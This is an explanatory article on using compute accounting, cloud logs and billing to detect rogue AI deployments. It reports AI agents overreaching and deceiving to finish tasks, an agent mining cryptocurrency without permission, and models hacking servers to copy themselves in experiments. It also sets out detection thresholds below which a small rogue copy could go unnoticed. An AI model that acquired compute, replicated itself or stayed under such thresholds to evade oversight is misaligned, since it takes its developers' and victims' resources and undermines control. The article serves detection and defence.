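# Compute accounting and unexplained resource use as signs of rogue AI activity

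## What a rogue AI would need compute for, and how much

Compute accounting compares the computing power that an organisation owns or uses with the amount that its known, authorised work explains. It bears on AI safety because an AI system can act only while a machine runs it. The machine's owner normally meters its use, charges for it, knows which customer rents it and pays for its electricity. An unauthorised system therefore tends to leave traces in ordinary commercial records. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that governments improve information sharing, including the tracking of compute resources, to help detect a loss of control over AI. It also warns that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

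Compute here means the computing power used to train or run AI systems. People measure it in arithmetic operations, money or accelerator-hours. An accelerator is a chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that does most of the arithmetic in AI work. A typical AI server holds eight accelerators, and an accelerator-hour is one accelerator running for one hour. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights by passing large amounts of data through the model. Inference runs the finished model to produce output one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. Telemetry is the stream of automatic readings from machines and accounts, such as how busy the chips are, how much data crosses the network, how many requests arrive and what they cost.

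A rogue AI that only runs a finished model would be harder to find than a secret training run because it would use far less compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and inference takes about two. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a deployment guide from an open-source project for running models, describes a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active per token, and more than 32 trillion tokens of training data. Training it would therefore take roughly 9 × 10²⁴ operations. A single copy that read and wrote ten thousand tokens per second for a year would use about 3 × 10²² operations, or one three-hundredth as many.

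### Rogue AI and rogue deployment

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside what its developer or operator authorised, whatever the cause. The term covers both a system with aims of its own and one that exceeds its authorisation while pursuing a task somebody gave it.

Overstepping is so far the better documented of the two. The *Progress Report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, counts actions such as breaking out of a restricted environment and "acquiring or using resources it was not meant to" as overreach. METR found that agents (models set up to take actions with software tools) routinely deceived or overreached on hard tasks, in order to finish them or appear to. It knew of no agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* attributes this deception and overreach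 to training that rewards models for solving the problem by whatever means they can find, or at least for convincing people that they have solved it. An agent trained this way might take extra accelerators just to finish a job faster. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that researchers linked with Alibaba said in December 2025 that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

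The related term "rogue deployment" describes the running copies. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, an early essay on the idea, applies the term to any deployment of a model that lacks the developer's safety measures. This includes an AI hacking its own data centre to run itself there unobserved, or a person running a stolen model on their own machines. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines it as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's definition is better suited to resource records, because such records can show whether anyone approved a use of machines but seldom show which safety measures were active.

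Redwood Research also gives a reason to expect such a deployment to use a noticeable amount of compute. Causing a catastrophe is hard, and unless the AI is wildly more capable than people, it would have to take a very large number of actions, each of which requires inference. Starting the deployment may still be easy, since an AI that does development work on a machine holding its own weights could launch an unmonitored copy with a few lines of code. The argument for noticeable compute use is weaker if the deployment needs only a short burst of computing to secure something larger, a possibility Redwood Research takes seriously.

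### Where the compute could come from

The nearest source of compute is the developer's own machines. The relevant records are the company's usage ledgers, the schedules that assign jobs to chips, and the chips' telemetry. Redwood Research describes an AI that has 100 GPU-hours approved for a fine-tuning run (a short additional training of an existing model) and spends some of them running an unauthorised agent. The ledger total would then match the approved total, and only a record of what the chips were doing could reveal the unauthorised use. At the other extreme, the AI controls most of a data centre without the staff noticing.

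A rogue AI could also steal compute from third parties by taking over their servers or using their credentials. The traces would then be in the victim's cloud bill and account telemetry, while the developer's ledger may show nothing unusual. Human intruders have carried out a similar theft. METR (2026) reported that an outsider had obtained one of its API keys, strings of characters that let software call a hosted model and charge the calls to an account. Staff traced the intrusion after realising that a large increase in model usage did not come from any evaluation. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* puts the usage at about $600,000 over three weeks. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so presumably no invoice drew attention to the usage.

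The remaining source is capacity that the AI rents or buys under a real or false identity. Every accelerator-hour is then paid for, and the provider's usage figures match its invoices. The problem is who the customer is, so identity and payment records are the useful ones. An AI might open an account itself, use the account of a person who gave it a card number, or recruit somebody to sign up on its behalf.

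All of these sources of compute use electricity. An accelerator draws power whoever controls it, but the meter records only the total for a machine, a row of machines or a building, and doesn't identify who used it. A rogue system could also use more than one source. It could begin on its developer's machines, steal a key to pay for its model calls and rent a server under an invented name, and each record holder would see only part of the operation.

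### Replication, from a threat model to an experiment

The idea that an AI might gather compute for itself predates any system able to do it. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, review older threat models, including METR's "autonomous replication and adaptation" and similar schemes at OpenAI and DeepMind, and find resource acquisition among the key capabilities they list. In 2024 METR published an analysis of "rogue replication", which treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Nobody would knowingly supply such agents with compute, so they would have to get it by theft or under false pretences. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes rogue replication in nearly the same terms, as agents that copy themselves, secure compute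 and evade shutdown until they form a self-sustaining population that outlives its task. It adds that an organisation may believe it has decommissioned instances that are still consuming resources, and that the actions of those instances remain attributable to the organisation.

In 2024 nobody had yet shown a model both breaking into a server and copying itself there. Pan, Dai and colleagues got an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download) to copy itself in 70% of trials, but they gave it direct access to the destination. In May 2026 the security research lab Palisade Research demonstrated both steps in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Agents received a single instruction to break into a named server and set up a working copy of a model there, together with the software to run it and the agent's own prompt. A run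 counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The open-weight models copied themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 run on their developers' servers and cannot reach their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters.

Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 29 of 36 runs (81%), and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36 (33%). The much smaller Qwen3.6-27B also reached 33%, with 16 successes in 48 runs, on a single A100, an accelerator several generations old. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs on two H100s. Success rates rose steeply over a year, as Opus 4, released in May 2025, had succeeded in 6% of runs. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those runs lowers its rate to 15%. The samples are also small, and the 95% confidence interval for Qwen3.6-27B's 33% is about 22 to 47%.

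In another trial, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. Without further human help, it copied itself to machines in the United States, then Finland, then India, with each copy launching the next. The whole process took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

This result may not fully carry over to real networks. The researchers told the agents to replicate, so the experiment measured ability and doesn't show whether a model would try unprompted. Air and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. Each target was deliberately given one simple weakness and had none of the defensive layers of a production system, and the prompt named the machine to attack. Outside the experiment, an agent would first have to find a reachable, exploitable server with enough accelerator memory, which Air and colleagues think would probably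 be the main bottleneck. Jeff Watkins, a consultant whom Live Science interviewed, said self-replication by a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos was "not currently feasible" because of the resources required. The outside experts also expected that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would look suspicious.

Getting a copy running, the step that leaves traces, failed most often. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target in 64% of runs but got a copy running in 19%. Each successful copy put about 119 gigabytes of weights on the server and started a new process on its accelerators. Air and colleagues list such transfers and unusual chip utilisation among the signals a defender could look for. They are cautious about these signals because companies that work with AI move large models and start inference servers every day, and because the agents varied their methods,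 sometimes downloading the weights from a public repository instead of copying them from the first machine. Detection may also come too late, since each replication took 30 to 60 minutes and the median organisation needs ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry estimate they cite.

The acquisition step was conjecture in the 2024 analysis, and this evidence demonstrates it under easy conditions. It also shows that a rogue system is less dependent on its own weights, since an agent confined to its developer's servers can install an open model elsewhere and have that model do the work. Whether this counts as self-replication is debatable, but the installed model still uses an accelerator. Meanwhile, companies have given autonomous replication less weight in their policies. Air and colleagues record that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once made it a trigger for stricter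 safeguards and no longer does, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not delay releases.

### The footprint in numbers

The compute a rogue AI would need depends mostly on which model it is and how many copies are running. The table lists the main cases.

| Form of the rogue system | Hardware | Data to move | Rental price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight model (Qwen3.6-27B) | One A100 | Under 119 GB | $1–2 |
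| Medium open-weight model (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B) | Two H100s | 119 GB | $5–8 |
| Large open-weight model (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | One server with eight H200s | About 893 GB | $20–32 or more |
| 13,000 copies of the medium model | 26,000 H100s | About 1.5 million GB | $65,000–104,000 |
| Agent that holds no weights | Any small server | About 50 KB | From nothing, plus model calls |

The hardware and prices for the small and medium models come from Air and colleagues, who add that the smaller Qwen models could fit on high-end consumer graphics cards. A copy running on such a card at home would not appear in cloud records.

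For a large model, the convenient unit of compute is one server with eight accelerators. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* confirms that the 1.6-trillion-parameter model runs on eight H200s in a single machine, and gives a loading time of 15 to 20 minutes for the weights on first start. vLLM's *GLM-5.3* fits a model of about 743 billion parameters on the same kind of server. The price in the table is extrapolated from two H100s at $5–8 an hour. That is $2.50–4 per accelerator, so eight would cost $20–32 an hour, and H200s, which have more memory, probably cost somewhat more. At $20–32 an hour, a year would cost between $175,000 and $280,000, which a modest fraud could cover. Watkins may well be right about the most powerful proprietary systems, but a large open model needs only one ordinary AI server, and its weights are already public. For a larger open model, with 2.8 trillion parameters,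 vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports tests on 16 accelerators of a newer type.

One copy of the weights can run many agents at once, so the number of agents doesn't reliably indicate the number of machines. The vLLM guide sets a limit of 512 simultaneous sequences for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on one server, and includes a benchmark with up to 512 concurrent requests of moderate length. NVIDIA tested a more demanding load, with long inputs like those agents accumulate and at least 50 tokens per second for each user. In that test, eight accelerators sustained four or eight sessions, depending on the configuration. A thousand agents could therefore need as few as two servers (16 accelerators) if they worked slowly and on short texts, or as many as 250 servers (2,000 accelerators).

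Thousands of separate copies would need far more hardware than one. Palisade Research built a public simulator that combines its measured success rates and replication times. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that, with Opus as the agent and an unlimited supply of targets, the simulator reached 13,000 replicas within twelve hours. The researchers present this as an upper limit. It is far from a forecast, because if each replica needed two H100s, as the Qwen model did in the experiment, the agents would have had to find and capture 26,000 of them in half a day. Owners would surely notice losing that many, though each might see only one or two machines behaving oddly.

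At the opposite extreme, an agent may carry no weights at all. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that calls a hosted model and defines each agent in a few text files of about 50 kilobytes. To replicate, the agent copies the files to another server, which takes about a second, and starts the framework there. The server can be tiny, and several hosting companies offer suitable ones free. The model calls cost money, which the agent might take from its user's card or earn from odd jobs, scams, donations or newly issued cryptocurrency. To the hosting company, the agent looks like any other web application that calls a language model. The computation runs in the model provider's data centre, spread over accelerators that serve many other customers, so the record that could expose the agent is the provider's log of who called the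 model and who paid. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests had already separated this "API only" case from the copying of weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* considers it a lesser danger than the escape of a model's weights, closer to a computer virus, but likely to appear sooner.

### The smallest use that matters

These activities use anywhere from a fraction of one processor to tens of thousands of accelerators, and no single record covers that range. A method that reliably detects a thousand stolen accelerators may be useless for detecting eight. An indicator is useful only if its detection threshold is below the amount of compute that the activity in question uses.

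The amount of compute use that matters depends on the scenario and can be very small. Redwood Research thinks it plausible that a deployment with 10 GPUs for one hour could take thousands of unrestricted steps towards a more lasting foothold. That is ten accelerator-hours, worth $10–40 at the prices above, whereas a large model on one server uses 5,760 accelerator-hours in a month. The smallest use an indicator can detect depends on how much ordinary activity surrounds it. Suppose a company runs 100,000 accelerators and can explain their use to within 1%. The unexplained part is then 1,000 accelerators, enough to run 125 copies of a model that needs eight accelerators per copy. Ten accelerator-hours would be about four millionths of the company's total for one day.

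In the theft from METR, intruders used $600,000 of model calls over three weeks, or about $1,200 an hour. At the rates in the table, that would rent between 37 and 60 eight-accelerator servers. The hardware behind the calls was probably smaller, since the price of a call includes the provider's margin, but the use was still many times what one copy of a large model needs, and METR took weeks to notice it.

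## Compute accounting inside an AI company

After its API key was stolen, METR added spending alerts to its keys where possible. A company that trains its own models can go further because it decides what runs on its machines. Every day, it can compare usage across all of them with known work. How much this helps depends on how small a discrepancy the company could notice.

### From the inventory to the reconciliation

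The ledger begins with an inventory of every accelerator the company owns or rents, listing its serial number, its location and the date it entered service. Capacity is the number of accelerators multiplied by the hours in the period, so a company with 100,000 accelerators has 2.4 million accelerator-hours a day. An accelerator missing from the inventory is a serious gap because its use is never counted, so somebody has to check the inventory against purchase records and the machines in the building. Some omissions are innocent, for example when technicians test new servers before registering them.

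The scheduler is the program that queues jobs and assigns each one to particular accelerators. Its log records each job's start time, end time and machines. Some work bypasses the scheduler, as when an engineer logs in to a server directly to repair it. A company may also give a team a block of machines for several weeks and let the team divide them up. The scheduler's log then has one long entry for the whole block, and only the team's own records can show what ran on those machines.

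Each job also carries labels, such as the person who submitted it, the project and the budget, so an auditor knows whom to ask about it. AI agents make these labels less reliable. 80,000 Hours explains that agents usually work with the tools and permissions of the employee who runs them, including the tools that start cloud jobs, so a job started by an agent may carry the employee's name even if the employee doesn't know about it.

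Utilisation readings come from the chips, typically every few seconds or minutes. They can reveal a chip that is busy when the scheduler has assigned it nothing, or idle in the middle of a job. The usual reading is the percentage of the interval in which the chip was running any program, so a chip at 100% may still be using only part of its arithmetic capacity.

A company that rents machines can also check the cloud provider's bill. Its main advantage is that another company writes it, so an intruder can't change it by altering the scheduler's log. But bills arrive late and often lump many jobs together. If the customer has reserved machines at a fixed price, the bill is the same whether they are busy or idle, so unauthorised work on them does not raise it.

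Reconciliation means matching these records with each other. It might turn up a busy accelerator with no recorded job, a billed server missing from the inventory, or a running job whose owner has left the company. Most of these mismatches will have ordinary explanations, but someone has to investigate each one.

### The accounting identity

Once the records agree on definitions, every accelerator-hour in a period falls under one of four headings:

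capacity = authorised work + idle time + failures + residual

Failures include repairs and time lost to crashes. The residual is capacity minus the other three. One day's ledger for a hypothetical company might look like this.

| Entry | Accelerator-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (100,000 accelerators for 24 hours) | 2,400,000 | 100% |
| Authorised work | 2,040,000 | 85% |
| Idle time | 216,000 | 9% |
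| Failures and repairs | 142,800 | 5.95% |
| Residual | 1,200 | 0.05% |

A residual of 1,200 accelerator-hours equals 50 accelerators running for 24 hours, enough to run six copies of a large open-weight model on eight accelerators each. The residual could equally come from a bookkeeping error.

Compute records can easily omit machine time or count it twice. Suppose a job crashes at 3:10 and the scheduler releases its machines at 3:25. Those 15 minutes could count as part of the job or as a failure, and if the job and failure records come from different systems, the time may appear in both or in neither. Omitting it raises the unexplained residual, while counting it twice lowers the residual, possibly below zero, and can offset the compute used by a rogue job elsewhere.

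The company also has to measure idle time directly. If it instead calculates idle time by subtracting jobs and failures from capacity, the residual will always be zero, and a rogue job on an unassigned machine will count as idle time. Utilisation readings are the natural safeguard, since a truly idle chip runs nothing.

### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have long relied on a similar sum. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and its term for the residual is "material unaccounted for", or MUF. IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, defines this for a given area and period as

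MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. If a plant starts with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg, its book inventory is 1,020 kg. If the operator then measures 1,017 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

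Whether 3 kg is alarming depends on the form of the material. Some material comes as separately identifiable units, such as reactor fuel assemblies. Inspectors can count these and check their identities, so MUF should be zero, and any other value calls for an investigation even if the cause proves to be a clerical mistake. For bulk material, meaning powders, liquids and gases, the IAEA expects a non-zero MUF, because every measurement has some error and because material lodges in pipes and filters, where operators can only estimate it. The operator combines the errors into an overall uncertainty and tests MUF against it. The national authority and the IAEA then run the same test.

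A company can account for accelerator-hours in bulk or by item. In bulk accounting, it subtracts one total from the other and inspects the difference, as in the table above. In item accounting, every accelerator-hour must have a named job and owner. The time that machines spend restarting, loading weights or waiting for a failed neighbour is roughly equivalent to the material stuck in the pipes.

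The comparison is weaker in two respects. First, lost uranium still exists and a later inventory may find it, but once an accelerator-hour has passed, only the records of it can be checked. Second, the IAEA verifies a plant's books independently and supplements them with surveillance and measures such as seals. An AI company usually audits its own ledger, which sits on computers that a rogue AI might be able to reach.

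Compute accounting has a speed advantage over nuclear material accounting. Nuclear operators traditionally close their material balance around an annual physical inventory, although some large plants now supply data in near real time. An AI company with automatic logs could close its compute balance every hour.

### The smallest residual that would raise an alarm

Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators and the errors in its daily compute ledger have a standard deviation of 0.1% of capacity, equivalent to 100 accelerators running all day. This is a generous assumption about the ledger's accuracy. When nuclear facilities balance their material accounts, the IAEA expects a relative uncertainty of 0.2% for enrichment, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for waste storage. However, these figures come from operating experience in the 1970s, and a nuclear balance usually covers much longer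 than a day.

The company does not want an alarm every week, so it sets the threshold at three standard deviations, or 300 accelerators. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a false alarm will occur about once in 740 days. Thirty-seven copies of a model that needs eight accelerators would use 296, just under the threshold. They would still have nearly an even chance of setting off the alarm on any given day, because the error would push the residual up about as often as down. The company would probably notice them within a few days. A single copy would only raise the daily chance of an alarm from 0.135% to about 0.175%.

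Averaging over many days helps if the errors are independent, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of days. If *m* accelerators are missing every day, the average residual reaches three standard deviations after *n* days, where

*n* = (300 / *m*)²

| Copies running continuously | Accelerators | Share of capacity | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 296 | 0.296% | 1 |
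| 10 | 80 | 0.08% | 14 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.04% | 56 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.008% | About 1,400 |

Halving the number of copies quadruples the time needed to detect them by averaging over many days, and a single copy could run for nearly four years before being detected. Averaging makes a short burst harder to detect. Redwood Research thinks ten accelerator-hours might be enough for a foothold. That is 1/240 of one day's standard deviation, and each day added to the average dilutes it further.

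Even four years is optimistic, because some errors are systematic. If the scheduler rounds every job up to the next full minute, it makes the same kind of error every day, and averaging doesn't remove it. A constant error of 0.01% of capacity is ten accelerators, which is more than one copy uses. The company could instead treat its usual residual as normal and watch for changes, but the usual level will shift whenever the company installs machines or updates its software. If a rogue copy was already running when the company set the baseline, the baseline also includes that copy's compute use.

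Dividing the account into smaller ones works better than averaging over longer periods. Suppose the company divides its accelerators into 100 clusters of 1,000 and balances each cluster's account separately. If the errors in different clusters are independent, an overall standard deviation of 100 accelerators corresponds to only 10 in each cluster. The alarm threshold for a cluster is then 30 accelerators. If a single copy stayed in one cluster, averaging would expose it after 14 days instead of 1,400. But the 100 separate alarms would together produce about one false alarm a week. The IAEA applies similar reasoning in nuclear safeguards, relating the size of each accounting area to how accurately inspectors can establish the balance there. For a large model, the smallest useful accounting area is a single server.

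### A named job for every accelerator-hour

Comparing one server's utilization readings with the schedule avoids the effect of accounting errors elsewhere in the company. If the server's eight accelerators are busy but the scheduler assigned them no job, all of that use is unexplained, and this is equally clear whether the company owns a hundred accelerators or a hundred thousand. How quickly the company detects the discrepancy depends on how often it compares the readings with the schedule. If it does so every few minutes, even a one-hour burst on ten accelerators should appear.

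Item accounting therefore avoids the statistical limit, but it fails when unauthorised work runs under a valid label, as in Redwood Research's example of the approved fine-tuning run. The OpenAI agents that attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026 were likewise taking part in one of OpenAI's own evaluations.

The weakness is that a label records what someone declared about the work, and nothing in the ledger measures the work itself. Operators reporting nuclear material to the IAEA make a related distinction, using one code for data measured in the area concerned and another, "labelled", for data carried over from a different area without a new measurement. By that standard, a job's duration is a measured entry, while its purpose is closer to a labelled one. Checking the purpose requires other evidence, such as whether the job produced the output its owner expected, or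 whether chip activity matched the declared kind of work.

Unauthorised use of a shared inference server can also be missing from the scheduler's log. A company may run one authorised job on thousands of accelerators for weeks to serve a model to its staff. An unauthorised agent that sends requests to this model starts no new job and occupies no new machine, so the log remains accurate but does not reveal the agent. A more useful record is a log of each request and the key or account behind it. Without one, the company would have to guess how much compute its agents ought to use. The published serving figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro imply that 30,000 agents could need anywhere from 470 to 60,000 accelerators, depending on the workload.

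Tighter rules about who may authorise work would help with some of this. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI already require two people to approve access to model weights. A similar rule for large jobs would stop an agent from using one employee's permissions to approve its own job. But a single copy of the agent could hide in a small job, and requiring two people to approve every small job would probably bring research to a halt.

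### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The best evidence on whether such a deployment could happen comes from METR's Frontier Risk Report, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes as it reasons), and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources to assess whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment and to keep it going against various levels of security.

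A shortage of compute partly explains why agents use resources without authorization. 80,000 Hours, in its account of the report, notes that agents usually work under compute limits and have to finish before their credits run out. In one case, somebody told Claude Opus 4.6 to use an older OpenAI model through an account that had no credit left. Opus reasoned that only the result would be scored, searched online for a free model and used that instead. The transgression was small, but it would not have shown up as unexplained use in the compute accounts of the company running the task, because the free model ran on another provider's machines.

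80,000 Hours reports that an agent could obtain roughly as much compute as the employee it worked for. At Anthropic, this was enough to run about one copy of an existing frontier model. That is far too little to trigger the company-wide residual alarm in the example above. Frontier models may well need more than eight accelerators, but even a copy that occupied 64 would use only about a fifth of the 300 needed to trigger the alarm.

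METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. It later specified in a progress report that the agents could not hide a deployment "of significant scale" from an active investigation, or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Part of the reason is the number of separate records. According to 80,000 Hours, an agent would have to evade cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring. If somebody became suspicious, the agent's transcripts, command histories, cloud records and credentials would all have to be consistent with one another. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic got past its agent monitoring with modest effort, but expected the company to catch a misaligned model within days, or at most weeks, if it took enough actions to achieve anything meaningful.

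This reassurance depends on someone investigating, and a small deployment might never prompt an investigation. The residual would not prompt one, for the reasons already given, but a strange line in a cloud bill might, or a job that its supposed owner doesn't recognise. Cloud logs and billing records are therefore most useful when someone checks individual items in them against other items, and much less useful as totals.

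The study is also limited as evidence because METR allowed any company to withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and let companies redact or anonymise what they had shared. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor central, though it stands by its conclusions. The study's age is probably a more important limitation, since METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a separate study of how far AI speeds up research at the company.

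### Thirty thousand agents to reconcile

Item accounting also has to handle a very large amount of legitimate work. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its own use of AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of its agents' decisions that month. An online monitor, which checks actions before the agents carry them out, blocked roughly one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month.

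A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the system flags one to two transcripts per thousand, which would put the total at between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week.

Suppose a company with 50 to 100 million transcripts a week recorded each one in its ledger, and software matched 99.99% of them to an authorised task. That would leave 5,000 to 10,000 unmatched entries a week, at least a hundred times as many as the 50 cases that now reach Anthropic's human reviewers. Nearly all would be missing labels, software faults or agents that had innocently kept running after finishing their task. Item accounting removes the measurement error of the bulk method but leaves a queue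 of exceptions, and a rogue agent could go unnoticed there for a long time. The company could shorten the queue by refusing to run anything without a valid label, but this would give a rogue agent a stronger reason to acquire one.

The labels may be losing some of their value. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, which Mint explains as completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. The supervisor may have authorised the task without seeing the dozens of jobs it led to. If an auditor asks whether one of those jobs was legitimate, the supervisor may only be able to say that it looks plausible.

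Developers publish little that would let outsiders check their compute accounting. Anthropic released a partial breakdown for one week of July 2026, in which safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute for the AI-driven part of that research. Anthropic describes both figures as conservative estimates, Business Today reports. They show that the company can attribute compute to purposes, at least roughly and for a sample week. Without total capacity and idle time, outsiders can't work out how much compute the company is unable to attribute.

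AI companies would object to fuller publication on commercial grounds. In its November assessment, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explains that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. A list of every job on a company's accelerators would presumably be at least as sensitive.

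Nuclear safeguards offer a partial answer to this problem. At a state's request, the IAEA may draw a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors can balance what enters against what leaves. An AI company could similarly disclose each cluster's capacity and residual while keeping the jobs secret. But this would be bulk accounting, and on any one day its detection threshold would be several copies per cluster at best. To check individual jobs, an outsider needs to see their labels and question their owners. Anthropic plans to allow something closer to that. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company intends to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own employees.

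## Signs of stolen compute in cloud accounts

An AI company can check its recorded compute use against a fixed total because it knows how many accelerators it has. Most cloud customers have no fixed total because they rent machines and model calls as needed, and an intruder with a customer's credentials can rent more in the customer's name. The customer therefore has to look for use that differs from its past use.

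Cloud customers and providers have had plenty of practice detecting stolen compute. In cryptojacking, a criminal uses someone else's computers without permission to mine cryptocurrency, earning coins by doing huge amounts of repetitive arithmetic. In LLMjacking, a term coined by the cloud security company Sysdig in May 2024, the criminal uses stolen credentials or exposed servers to run AI models at the victim's expense. Intruders often need only a valid login. Google found in its cloud threat report for the first half of 2026 that compromised identities lay behind 83% of compromises. An intruder with a valid login looks like a paying customer to the provider until the pattern of use suggests otherwise.

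### What the logs record

Cloud activity logs contain two broad kinds of entry. Management events record changes to an account, such as starting a machine, creating a user or turning on a service. Data events record the use of a service, such as a single request to a model. *Cloud Service Hijacking*, a guide from the security company Red Canary (last updated in 2025), explains that providers usually log management events by default, but customers have to switch on logging for data events and may pay noticeably more to store them. Customers can also check utilisation readings, network records and bills.

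| Signal | What the log contains | Usual baseline | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New machine type or region | Who started which machine, where and when | Types and regions the account has used before | Minutes |
| Quota growth | Requests for a higher limit | The current limit and past requests | Minutes, and before the extra use begins |
| Sustained high utilisation | How busy each processor is | The account's daily and weekly rhythm | Hours to days |
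| Traffic to mining pools | Addresses that each machine contacts | A list of known pools | Minutes |
| Unusual request volume | Model calls and tokens for each key | That key's normal hourly use | Minutes to an hour |
| Billing alarm | Charges for each service | A budget or a forecast | Hours to a day |

The delays are approximate and apply only if the customer has switched on the relevant log and a person or an alerting program is watching it.

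A new machine type or region is most informative in an account that normally uses few of either. If a retailer has only ever run small web servers in Frankfurt, eight accelerators in São Paulo need an immediate explanation. An AI company may rent accelerators wherever it can find them, so the same entry in its log means little. Activity in a dormant service is a similar warning sign. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* reports that in several incidents investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, the victim's AI services were off until the intruders turned them on.

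A quota is the provider's limit on how many machines an account may run or how many tokens it may process per minute. An intruder who needs more has to request an increase, which gives the provider a chance to ask questions before the extra use begins. Quotas provide no such check on an intruder who stays within them. In one of the Mandiant cases, intruders used up a company's AI quotas to serve customers of a resale business. The company's staff might notice such a theft when their own requests start to fail.

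Sustained high utilisation is a classic sign of mining. Web servers tend to be busy by day and quiet at night, whereas mining software runs at a steady rate around the clock because idle time earns nothing. Distinguishing mining from a temporary rush takes at least a day or so of readings. The standard readings may cover only a machine's main processor, in which case the customer has to install extra software to see how busy the accelerators are.

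Defenders can spot traffic to a mining pool without a record of the account's normal activity. A pool splits the computation and the earnings among many miners, so each miner has to stay in contact with the pool's server. Security companies keep lists of these servers, and a single matching connection can trigger an alert within minutes. The lists include only known pools, but few businesses have an innocent reason to contact one.

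Request volumes are hard to judge. Red Canary calls anomaly detection one of the main ways to find malicious activity in the cloud, but "incredibly difficult in practice". A company that uses no generative AI can treat any model call as suspicious and expect few false alarms. A company that does use it has to look for subtler differences, such as unfamiliar client software or a long-lived key where its staff normally use temporary credentials. The available detail also depends on the provider. Google Cloud customers can't turn off the log of administrative activity, while Microsoft Azure customers have poor visibility unless they place an additional gateway in front of the model service.

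Billing alarms are the simplest signs to understand and among the slowest. In ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*, Allan Juma of the security company ESET points out that cloud platforms warn about unusual spending only if the customer has set up the alerts. Google also recommends spending caps and advises companies to have security teams review billing data alongside the finance department. Juma adds that login records can show "impossible travel", in which someone uses an account from places that make no sense for the business.

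### The ROME case

The incident in which an experimental agent mined cryptocurrency on its developer's machines shows how several of these records work together. *Let It Flow*, a technical paper that a team linked with Alibaba published on 31 December 2025, gives the original account. The team was developing ROME, a model that carries out software tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. It trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Each attempt ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access.

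Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach resources on the internal network, and some of the traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as a conventional security incident, suspecting misconfigured controls on outgoing traffic or a break-in by an outsider.

The violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its system telemetry and its records of the agent's training. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The team found in the model's logs for those episodes that the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic.

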